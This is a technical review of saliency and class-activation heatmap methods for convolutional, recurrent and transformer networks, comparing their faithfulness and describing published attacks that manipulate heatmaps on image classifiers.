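Another approach is to compute a map at each layer and combine the maps. Rebuffi and colleagues tried this with existing methods and with their own, NormGrad, which scores each position by how much it would contribute to the layer's weight update in a training step. In the simplest case, the score is the magnitude of the activation vector at that position times the magnitude of the gradient vector there. Magnitudes are never negative, so this score can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A selective version keeps only the positive products of activation and gradient.

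They combined the layers' maps by adding or multiplying them, and tried four ways of weighting the layers. The table gives pointing-game accuracy on the difficult images of PASCAL VOC07, where the object is small and at least one other class is present.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG16, best layer | VGG16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 81.9% | 83.8% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
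| Selective NormGrad | 77.0% | 79.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| NormGrad | 72.2% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3% | 82.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Guided back-propagation | 67.9% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 51.6% |

Combining layers helped gradient times activation most, and the combined version beat every other method in the study. But combining layers lowered Grad-CAM's accuracy on VGG16 by six points, presumably because the poor maps from early layers diluted the good map from the final one. Where combining helped, the gain was only two or three points, measured between the best combination and the best single layer on the same images.

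In *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues use the same product of gradient and activation in DeepMaps. The method adds up the channels at each layer, takes absolute values, rescales the layer's map to between 0 and 1, enlarges it, and sums the layers. Apart from replacing biases with activations, DeepMaps differs from FullGrad mainly in when it rescales. FullGrad rescales every channel separately, so coarse maps dominate the total because deep layers have more channels. DeepMaps rescales after adding up the channels, which gives each layer equal weight.

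Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues had a good reason to drop the biases in VGG-16. For an image of a gazelle with a class score of 23.7, the biases of nearly every convolutional layer contributed less than 1% of the score. DeepMaps beat FullGrad and Grad-CAM on that network. On ResNet-50, where biases matter more, the researchers describe DeepMaps only as competitive.

*Deep Integrated Explanations* (Elisha, 2023) applies integrated gradients to the activations of several layers and averages the resulting maps. At each of 10 steps between a baseline and the actual activations, the method combines the gradient with the activations. Elisha found that this gives better maps than using the gradient alone. The best versions used only the last two or three layers, which suggests that early layers add little that the deep ones lack.

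SISE treats the layers more like a sequence of filters. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, compute its maps in four steps:

1. Take the feature maps at the end of each convolutional block.
2. Discard the channels whose average gradient for the class is zero or negative.
3. Use each remaining channel as a mask on the image, as in Score-CAM, and average the masks in each block according to the class scores they produce.
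4. Starting with the earliest block, add each map to the next one and keep only the regions that the deeper map marks as active.

The last step lets early layers sharpen the map but not add new regions to it. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with ResNet-50, SISE placed 66.1% of its attribution on the labelled object, compared with 60.1% for Grad-CAM. When the network was given only the highest-scoring 15% of pixels, its confidence fell by 30.9% with SISE and 35.8% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did slightly better on the overlap between the top 20% of pixels and the object (32.2% against 31.4%). SISE took 9.21 seconds per image and Grad-CAM 19 milliseconds. Discarding more channels cut SISE's time to 0.65 seconds with a slight loss of quality. SISE also changes how the channels are chosen and weighted, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from combining layers.

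### Carrying a deep map down to the pixels

FG-CAM, by Qiu and colleagues, starts at the last convolutional layer instead of computing a new map at each depth. It multiplies each channel there by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight, then passes the values back through the convolutional layers with the z⁺-rule. It adds up the channels only when it reaches the chosen layer.

They compared the maps at three pooling layers of VGG-16 using insertion tests, where a higher score is better, and deletion tests, where a lower score is better.

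| Method | Test | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Insertion | 0.439 | 0.300 | 0.233 |
| | Deletion | 0.154 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| LayerCAM | Insertion | 0.566 | 0.541 | 0.513 |
| | Deletion | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.085 |
| FG-CAM, from Grad-CAM | Insertion | 0.602 | 0.592 | 0.586 |
| | Deletion | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

FG-CAM lost very little as the grid became finer. At the pixel level, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.521, compared with 0.454 for LRP. Both methods use the same rules in the convolutional layers and differ in how they treat the layers above, so the gain probably comes from the deep map FG-CAM starts with. FG-CAM may also share the z⁺-rule's insensitivity to later layers, in which case the fine detail in its maps does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

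### Testing a map by inserting and deleting pixels

Many of these comparisons use insertion and deletion tests because they measure the network's response and need no labelled objects. Both tests plot the class probability against the share of the image restored or removed, and the score is the area under the curve. If the probability in a deletion test starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed, the area is about 0.21. A map that ranked the important pixels last would keep the probability high for longer and give a larger area.

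Herdt and colleagues used these tests to compare hidden layers with the two usual choices, the input and the last convolutional layer. A hidden layer beat the input in six of eight comparisons across four networks and two tests. The best map overall also beat Grad-CAM in every case. The table gives each method's best score across all the layers they tried, for two standard ImageNet networks.

| Network | Test | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Grad-CAM at the last layer |
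|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Insertion | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.648 |
| | Deletion | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.706 | 0.683 | 0.531 | 0.684 |
| | Deletion | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.147 |

Both the method and the layer mattered. On insertion, the plain gradient scored clearly worse than Grad-CAM at every layer, and integrated gradients on ResNet-50 merely equalled it. The comparison also favours the hidden layers, because Grad-CAM had one layer and one version of the network, while the other methods could use the best of many. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to the image, the best insertion score came from the input.

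Some of the winning maps explain a slightly modified network. ResNets shrink their grids with convolutions that move two positions at a time, so neighbouring activations are multiplied by different weights and receive different gradients. For example, if a 2-by-2 filter has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and the image is uniform, one position in every four has a gradient of −1 and the others have 1. These differences produce a checkerboard pattern in the heatmap. To remove it, Herdt and colleagues replaced these convolutions with trained substitutes that treat all positions alike, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. Both of the best insertion scores in the table come from a network modified in this way.

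On average, the substitutes improved DeepLIFT's insertion score by 2.1% but worsened its deletion score by 11.8%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely more heavily on certain pixels because of how it skips positions. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately describes the original network, and removing it makes the map easier to read but less faithful.

Deletion and insertion tests can also mislead, because a map's resolution affects its scores. In Qiu and colleagues' results, LayerCAM's deletion score improved as the grid became finer, while its insertion score got worse. The same happened with FG-CAM, and in Herdt and colleagues' table, DeepLIFT's best deletion scores came from an earlier block than its best insertion scores. Removing scattered pixels can quickly disrupt a prediction, but restoring them doesn't give the network a recognisable object. A ranking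 of layers based on one of these tests may therefore reflect the maps' resolution more than their faithfulness.

Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues point out an extreme case of this problem, in which a map of random numbers can score well on a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Changing many random pixels is likely to disrupt a modern network's predictions, so the probability then drops because the image is unnatural. Du and colleagues attributed similar artefacts to perturbation methods.

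The scores in the two studies aren't comparable, because Qiu and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with blurred ones, while Herdt and colleagues set them to grey. Grey was also the baseline for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients at the input. This may have given those maps an advantage, because they measure each pixel's contribution relative to the same value the test replaces it with.

Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues propose two changes. One is to record when the network's decision changes instead of how far the class score falls, because the score may fall a lot without changing the label. The other is to compare each map with maps that the same method produced for other, randomly chosen images. If a map made for a photograph of a fish predicts the effect of removing pixels from a photograph of a bird as well as the bird's own map does, the good score doesn't show that the bird's map captures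 anything specific to that photograph.

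## Can a heatmap built from deep features highlight regions the network never used?

It can, because class activation maps assume that a position in a deep feature map corresponds to the same place in the image, and that a single weight per channel suits every position in that channel. Neither assumption always holds. Attackers have also found ways to manipulate the maps.

### From a grid cell back to the image

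The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* accepts a "huge leap of trust" about position because convolutional units have limited receptive fields. Draelos and Carin accept enlarging a coarse map for much the same reason. Neighbouring units also have neighbouring receptive fields in the image, so a cell at the top left of the grid responds mainly to the top left of the image.

How much this guarantees depends on the size of the fields. In a network with n layers of k-pixel-wide filters that move one pixel at a time, the theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, but the pixels inside it don't all matter equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. For a single row of pixels and four layers of 3-wide filters, the field is 9 pixels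 wide and the numbers of paths are

1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1.

If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 19 times as much influence as a pixel at the edge. With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels for n layers of k-wide filters. For 20 layers of 3-wide filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15. This central region is the effective receptive field. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field's width grows linearly.

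The proof covers simplified networks, but Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a trained network that labels street scenes. Its deepest units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. This supports the textbook's argument, since deep layers apparently keep more information about position than their theoretical fields suggest. However, each grid cell in this network covered a 16-by-16-pixel square, so a heatmap would mark a square that size for an activation that depended on an area about nine times as wide.

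Enlarging the map hides this difference. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so 49 numbers cover 50,176 pixels. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) warn that smooth interpolation leads non-experts to believe that the method scored every pixel. They studied networks that classify a picture by comparing its deep features with stored examples, such as the head of a blue jay. These networks show the matching part by enlarging a grid of similarity scores and drawing a box around the highest values. In most of the networks that earlier studies used this way, the average theoretical receptive field covered the whole image, and the smallest average, for VGG-19, was about 70%.

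Carmichael and colleagues also point out that the map is enlarged the same way whatever the network's architecture. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, the cells would no longer match the image, but the enlarged map would look just as convincing. If the swap came just before a final average pooling, it wouldn't even change the network's output, because an average doesn't depend on order. Ordinary convolutional networks don't contain such a layer, but the example shows that the match between grid and image comes from the architecture and that the heatmap method includes no check for it.

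Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the match on bird photographs. They left the pixels inside the box unchanged and altered those outside it to lower the similarity score, which fell by 75% in one example. The effect was smaller with VGG-16 than with a ResNet, which they attribute to VGG's narrower receptive fields. They also reduced the effect by training the networks to give similar scores when everything outside the highlighted region was masked. Because they searched for the most harmful changes, their results show that pixels outside the box can affect the score but don't measure how much those pixels contributed to it on the original photograph.

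### One weight for every position

A grid cell can also receive a high score when the later layers don't use it. Suppose a channel has the activations (2, 3) and the classifier uses only the first position, with a weight of 1, so the logit is 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradient (1, 0) to 0.5 and multiplies the activations by it. The resulting map, (1, 1.5), marks the unused position more strongly than the used one. HiResCAM skips the averaging and gives (2, 0), which matches each position's contribution to the logit.

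Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM can rescale a channel's pattern or reverse its sign, but can't change its shape. It can therefore miss real evidence as well as show evidence that isn't there. If the second position had a weight of −2, the true contributions would be 2 and −6. The average gradient would be −0.5 and the map would be (−1, −1.5). The ReLU would set both values to zero, leaving the map blank even though the first position supports the class.

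Neither error can occur at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet or DenseNet, where the two methods give the same map. Draelos and Carin therefore used versions that had no pooling and one fully connected layer after the convolutions. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes in both networks.

People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method made each. For sofas, the workers judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the object 80% of the time and HiResCAM's 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also looked bigger and rounder for most classes.

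In chest scans where a network had predicted lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted regions in the lungs for the same network and scans. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might mistakenly conclude that the network had learned to use the wrong organ.

### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this error in a network whose unused region they knew in advance. They modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, then fixed at zero every weight from the bottom nine rows to the next layer. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet as usual. The trained network labeled 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

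The top five rows of cells have receptive fields that extend well down the image, so the network still receives information from the upper 170 rows of pixels. Only the bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the prediction, so a faithful heatmap should be blank there.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used DALL·E 3 to generate images of one animal stacked on another. They scored each heatmap by dividing its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) within the blind zone by its norm over the whole image. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%.

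| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so gradients can't be the only cause. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight. Searching for better weights doesn't solve the problem, since Opti-CAM does this and scored worse than Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM did worst, probably because it shows the dominant pattern in the activations regardless of class.

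HiResCAM avoids this error but misplaces the influence of some pixels. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% can't affect the prediction. Pixels in the remaining 37% can affect it through the receptive fields of the upper cells, but HiResCAM assigns their influence to those cells' positions higher in the image. It scores each cell correctly but still assumes that the cell represents the patch of image at the same position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't measure how much the pixels in this 37% mattered, but work on effective receptive fields suggests that the lowest of them matter very little.

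The same study proves a theorem about a much simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including at positions that the linear layer ignores. The guaranteed minimum for this expected score is higher where the image is brighter.

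The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The expected score is positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Before that step, positive and negative sums are equally likely, since reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer also reverses the sign of the weighted sum that Grad-CAM computes. The theorem also doesn't cover trained weights or several fully connected layers. The masked VGG shows that the problem can persist after training in a realistic network, but its test images make the error more likely by placing an animal of the predicted class in the blind zone. Grad-CAM failed similarly in the DiFull test, which also cuts off parts of the picture. An ordinary VGG weights positions differently rather than ignoring some completely, so the size of the error there is harder to predict.

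### Fooling the classifier and the heatmap together

Du and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues described their maps as robust because the maps still marked the original object after a tiny change to the image had fooled the classifier. Those attacks targeted only the prediction. In their 2018 study of attacks on heatmaps, Zhang and colleagues targeted the heatmap as well. Their attack, ADV², searches for an altered image x that minimises

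−log f_t(x) + λ · ‖g(x) − m_t‖².

Here f_t(x) is the probability of the class the attacker wants, g(x) is the heatmap, and m_t is the heatmap the attacker wants. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the alteration imperceptible. The attacker needs full access to the network and the heatmap method.

They tested ADV² on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network, with randomly chosen target classes. It produced the wrong label every time against CAM on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with an average confidence of about 1. On ResNet-50, the CAM of the attacked image differed from the original by 0.05 per pixel on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary attack on the prediction changed the CAM by 0.22.

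In another test, the attacker's heatmap was a rectangle or circle placed at random:

| Heatmap method (ResNet-50) | Attack success | Average distance from the attacker's map | Average distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 100% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Trained mask network | 100% | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask | 99% | 0.15 | 0.42 |

CAM, the only method in this test that builds its map directly from the classifier's deep features, followed the attacker's map most closely, so using deep features evidently doesn't protect a map from manipulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are harder to control because the attack has to change the prediction, which tends to change the gradients. They prove that when integrated gradients uses the original image as the baseline, the absolute scores add up to at least the change in the prediction.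 This rules out a blank map, but the attacker can still choose where many of the scores fall.

These attacks don't prove that the maps are wrong. In ResNet-50, CAM shows exactly how much each grid cell contributes to a logit, apart from the bias, even for an altered image. The attack may have moved the evidence for the new class to the place the attacker chose, and the map would then be correct at the level of the grid.

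Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, avoided this ambiguity by changing only a 64-by-64-pixel patch in one corner, about 8% of the image, so any change in the label must be caused by the patch. They optimised the patch to produce a randomly chosen label. In a second version, they also penalised any Grad-CAM score inside the patch.

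| Network | Success, ordinary patch | Heatmap inside it | Success, hidden patch | Heatmap inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The hidden patch's share of the heatmap was no larger than its share of the image, even though the patch had caused the error. Averaging the gradients can't explain this for ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, because averaging makes no difference in those networks. One possible explanation is that the patch changed the activations of cells elsewhere whose receptive fields include it. Another is that it lowered the logits of rival classes, an effect that a map for the new class doesn't show.

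The hidden patches also affected occlusion maps. In a network trained with object outlines to produce better heatmaps, the share of the occlusion map inside the patch fell from 80.4% to 31.6%. Subramanya and colleagues therefore describe the patch as hidden from both Grad-CAM and occlusion, although 31.6% is still nearly four times the patch's share of the image, and only 3.2% of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the patch. Occlusion may have done better partly because the attack didn't target it.

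### Changing the network instead of the image

An attacker who controls the network can choose its heatmaps without changing any image. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, added a channel to VGG-16's last convolutional layer that always contained a smiley. They gave the channel very large activations and large weights in the next layer, then adjusted the biases to cancel its effect on the output. The Grad-CAM heatmap showed the smiley for every photograph, while accuracy stayed at 71.59%.

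In a network with two positions, the extra channel might have activations of (0, 100) and a weight of 10 at both positions. It adds 1,000 to the logit, and a bias of −1,000 cancels this. The channel's gradient is 10 everywhere, so Grad-CAM adds (0, 1,000) to the map, which outweighs every real feature. HiResCAM adds the same, because its guarantee excludes the bias. A method that compared each activation with its average over many images would assign this channel zero attribution, because its activations never change.

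A user who looked at several maps would soon notice the smiley. Another version of the attack is harder to detect because it changes the heatmap only when a particular sticker appears in the picture, and then highlights the sticker. Viering and colleagues write that Grad-CAM is "not 'broken'", since it is useful for normally trained networks and nobody designed it for manipulated ones. They add that their altered networks classify images as well as the original and should therefore have a valid explanation too. The attack matters most to people who download a network or pay someone else to train it.

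Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of heatmap as a defence against altered images. In their test, CAM's maps for images optimised against the other three methods were not close to its maps for the original images. But an attacker who knows about the comparison could target all the methods at once.

### Ordinary networks and current practice

Without an attacker, the risk of highlighting unused regions depends mainly on what follows the chosen layer. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend networks on which CAM or HiResCAM is exact. For other networks, they knew of no gradient method guaranteed to produce class-specific maps that highlight only the locations the network used. The usual method hasn't changed much since. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches Grad-CAM with one averaged weight per channel and an enlarged map. *CAM-Guided Saliency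 Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) discusses both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and uses class activation maps to decide which parts of an image to erase during training. If such a map marks a region the classifier ignores, erasing that region removes no evidence the classifier was using.

Recent work also shows that Grad-CAM can identify regions that matter. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested it on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them gave a deletion score of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order (lower is better). Grad-CAM also scored better than Grad-CAM++ on deletion and insertion, although Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps around the fingers. The study concludes that the network uses the whole hand, so Grad-CAM's broader maps seem to have been more faithful here.

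The deletion result shows that the highlighted regions contain evidence the network needs, but not that every highlighted region contains such evidence. If a map marks both the hand and an unused piece of background, deleting the hand still makes the probability drop sharply, and the score can remain much better than random. To find a false highlight, researchers would have to alter each marked region separately, or use a network known to ignore a specific part of the image, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did.

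## How does the idea carry over to recurrent networks and transformers?

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, the hidden state, after each word. A classifier usually uses only the final state. In their 2018 survey, Du and colleagues mentioned both guided feature inversion and a method that divides a recurrent network's prediction among the words of a text. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) present the second method, which they call REAT, in full in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*.

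The hidden state after the tenth word also summarises the first nine, so a score for that state isn't a score for the tenth word alone. REAT therefore scores the change that each word makes to the state.

### Splitting a prediction among words

The simplest way to measure that change is to subtract the previous state from the new one, h_t − h_{t−1}. This assumes that the network keeps everything it has read. But the two common types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, have gates that discard part of the old state at each step. REAT takes this into account by writing the update as

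h_t = α_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + h̃_t,

where α_t is the share of each number that the network keeps and h̃_t is what the new word adds. The logit for class c is a weighted sum of the final state, W_c h_T. Tracing the updates backwards gives each word the score

S(x_t) = W_c[(h_t − α_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) ⊙ α_{t+1} ⊙ … ⊙ α_T].

The part in round brackets is the word's own addition, and the remaining factors are the shares of it that survive each later step.

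Suppose the text is "fun, tedious", the hidden state is a single number starting at 0, and its weight for positive sentiment is 5. After "fun", the state is 0.8. At "tedious", the network keeps a quarter of that, 0.2, and adds −0.6, so the state becomes −0.4 and the logit is 5 × −0.4 = −2.

| Word | Simple difference | REAT |
|---|---|---|
| fun | 5 · 0.8 = 4 | 5 · 0.8 · 0.25 = 1 |
| tedious | 5 · (−0.4 − 0.8) = −6 | 5 · (−0.4 − 0.2) = −3 |
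| Total | −2 | −2 |

The scores in both versions add up to the logit, but the simple difference credits "fun" with evidence that the network later discarded. However, REAT's scores don't predict the effect of deleting a word. Deleting "tedious" would raise the logit to 4. That rise of 6 is twice what the word's score of −3 suggests, because "tedious" also made the network discard most of the evidence from "fun", and REAT subtracts that loss from the score for "fun".

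The method needs one forward pass and no gradients or altered texts. For GRUs, α_t is the value of a gate. For LSTMs, Du and colleagues approximate it by ignoring one of the network's nonlinear functions.

REAT's score for a phrase equals the sum of its scores for the words in that phrase, because the intermediate states cancel in the phrase formula, although they also present phrase scores as an advantage over methods that can only add up word scores. Any sensitivity to context comes from the hidden states. In "not dislike", for example, the network has already processed "not" when it updates its state for "dislike".

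The faithfulness test used 142 film reviews, each made up of two statements joined by "but". It measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability after the higher-scoring statement was deleted. The bidirectional GRU reads the text in both directions.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
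| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| Simple difference | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

REAT did best on all three networks, although its lead over gradient times input on the GRU was tiny. The simple difference is computed from the same hidden states as REAT but did much worse, so the gain came from modelling how the network uses those states, not just from having access to them.

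A second test used reviews with both a positive and a negative adjective, and counted how often the positive word received the higher score for positive sentiment. REAT came first or tied for first in five of six comparisons. The test measures agreement with human-labelled word lists, so it is weaker evidence about the network.

The scores can help with debugging. In one example, an LSTM misclassified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative, with 99.97% confidence. REAT assigned "terribly" the largest contribution to this prediction. When Du and colleagues replaced the word with "extremely", the prediction changed to positive with 81.29% confidence, which confirms that the network had relied on "terribly".

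### Why a transformer has no ready-made feature map

Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks for text. The image model ViT-B/16 splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and turns each into a patch token, giving 196 in total. It also adds a class token, which the classifier uses for its prediction.

Each of the 12 layers has two parts. The first, the attention block, computes a weight for every token in the input, with weights that sum to one, and uses them to average lists of numbers called values, which the network computes from the tokens. It does this separately for each token, and several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own weights. The second part, the MLP, is a small network that processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, and this running total is called the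 residual stream.

Convolutions tie each unit to one region of the image, but a single attention block can bring information from any patch to any token. Tokens keep their order, so software can arrange them in a 14-by-14 grid. But Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this grid is only for display and doesn't mean the network represents space that way. The residual stream ties a token to its own patch to some extent, because each layer adds to what was already there, but the architecture doesn't determine how strong that tie remains in deep layers.

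The same difficulty arises when the information bottlenecks described earlier assign a layer's bits to words or patches. Some of the methods below trace the mixing back to the input, and the others treat each token in a layer as if it still represented the word or patch at its position.

### Following attention back to the input

Attention weights look like a ready-made heatmap, but in deep layers they point to tokens that have already absorbed information from elsewhere. Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the weights back through the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix W over the heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream:

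A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. The row for the class token in the product is the heatmap.

In an example two-layer network with a class token and patches P and Q, the class token attends only to P in layer 2, so raw attention gives P all the credit. But in layer 1, P attended only to Q, while the class token attended only to itself. After the mixing step, the P token entering layer 2 is half P and half Q. Rollout therefore assigns 0.5 to the class token's starting value, 0.25 to P and 0.25 to Q.

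Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word. Its correlation was 0.70, but it takes far longer to compute.

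The correlations with input gradients were much weaker for a larger model, a version of DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment. They were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout uses the attention weights but ignores the MLPs and the values that the weights multiply. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states evolve. Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because its calculation doesn't depend on the class. All its matrices are non-negative, so it can't represent evidence against a class, and multiplying many of them tends to make the rows of the product alike. Sixt and colleagues proved a similar convergence for the z⁺-rule. Such convergence would explain why rollout often makes tokens look equally important, a problem that Su and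 Luo (2026) also describe in *What Helps—and What Hurts*.

### Bringing in the class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. They propagate relevance back from the class logit to each layer's attention weights with rules like those of LRP, and also compute the logit's gradient with respect to those weights. For each layer they form

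Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺,

where R is the relevance, ∇A is the gradient and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. They multiply these matrices across layers, as in rollout.

The gradient separates the classes. Suppose the class token gives a zebra patch and an elephant patch attention weights of 0.5 each, and the gradients of the "zebra" logit with respect to these weights are 2 and −1. If we use the attention weights in place of the relevance to keep the arithmetic simple, the products are 1 and −0.5, and setting the negative product to zero leaves only the zebra patch. Rollout would give both patches the same score.

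*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) compared these maps after imperceptibly altering the images to disturb the network. The test measured how well each map separated foreground from background in ImageNet pictures. On a standard vision transformer, the method of Chefer and colleagues labelled 73% of pixels correctly and rollout 72%. Both scored 0.52 for overlap with the object. Chefer and colleagues had reported 80% and 0.62 for their own method on unaltered pictures, so the attack evidently reduced its accuracy somewhat. But this test doesn't measure whether a map can distinguish one class from another, which is the main advantage of using gradients.

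Chefer and colleagues also explained why ordinary relevance propagation fails in attention blocks. The network computes both attention weights and values from its tokens, then multiplies them. With a weight of 0.5 and a value of 6, the output is 3. Gradient times input assigns 6 · 0.5 = 3 to the weight and 0.5 · 6 = 3 to the value, so the total relevance is 6, double the output.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) restores the balance by giving each factor half, here 1.5. It also has a rule for the softmax that produces the attention weights, so relevance can continue to the tokens that determined them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only within the attention blocks and not to the MLPs. The usual rule for an MLP's activation function passes a unit's relevance through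 unchanged.

In practice, the procedure multiplies the input by a modified gradient, R = x ⊙ ∇̃z, where z is the output to explain. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form because it needs only one backward pass, with small changes to the rules at attention, normalisation and activation functions. AttnLRP is thus a back-propagation method whose rules account for the intermediate layers. When it reports only scores for input tokens, it discards the relevance of those layers, as LRP does for images.

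### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

The most obvious way to get a class activation map from a transformer is to treat the 196 patch tokens as grid positions and the numbers in each token as channels. Grad-CAM can then proceed as usual. The difficulty is that a transformer layer computes several sets of numbers that could serve as the feature map. Wall and colleagues list six:

- the tokens after the normalisation that precedes attention
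- the attention weights
- the output of each attention head
- the tokens after the normalisation that precedes the MLP
- the MLP's output
- the residual stream at the end of the layer.

The channel weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or from those of the class token. With 12 layers, this already gives 12 · 6 · 2 = 144 possible maps for one picture and one class. Wall and colleagues drew them for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. They didn't test which maps were faithful, which would take more than one photograph.

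They then read 175 papers published since 2021 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers, and checked what each paper cited for the procedure.

| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the procedure or cited a transformer version as its basis | 26 |
| Cited a transformer version without saying that it used it | 18 |
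| Cited only a software library | 17 |
| Cited nothing | 13 |

The search covered a few open-access sources, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct procedures among the 26 papers in the second row, and several of the descriptions didn't give the exact numbers used or explain how to combine the heads. A reader who knows only that a paper "used Grad-CAM" can't reproduce its map. The missing detail also lets researchers choose the most convincing picture, whether or not they mean to. In 40 of the 175 papers, researchers used the maps in a larger system or a quantitative evaluation, not just as illustrations.

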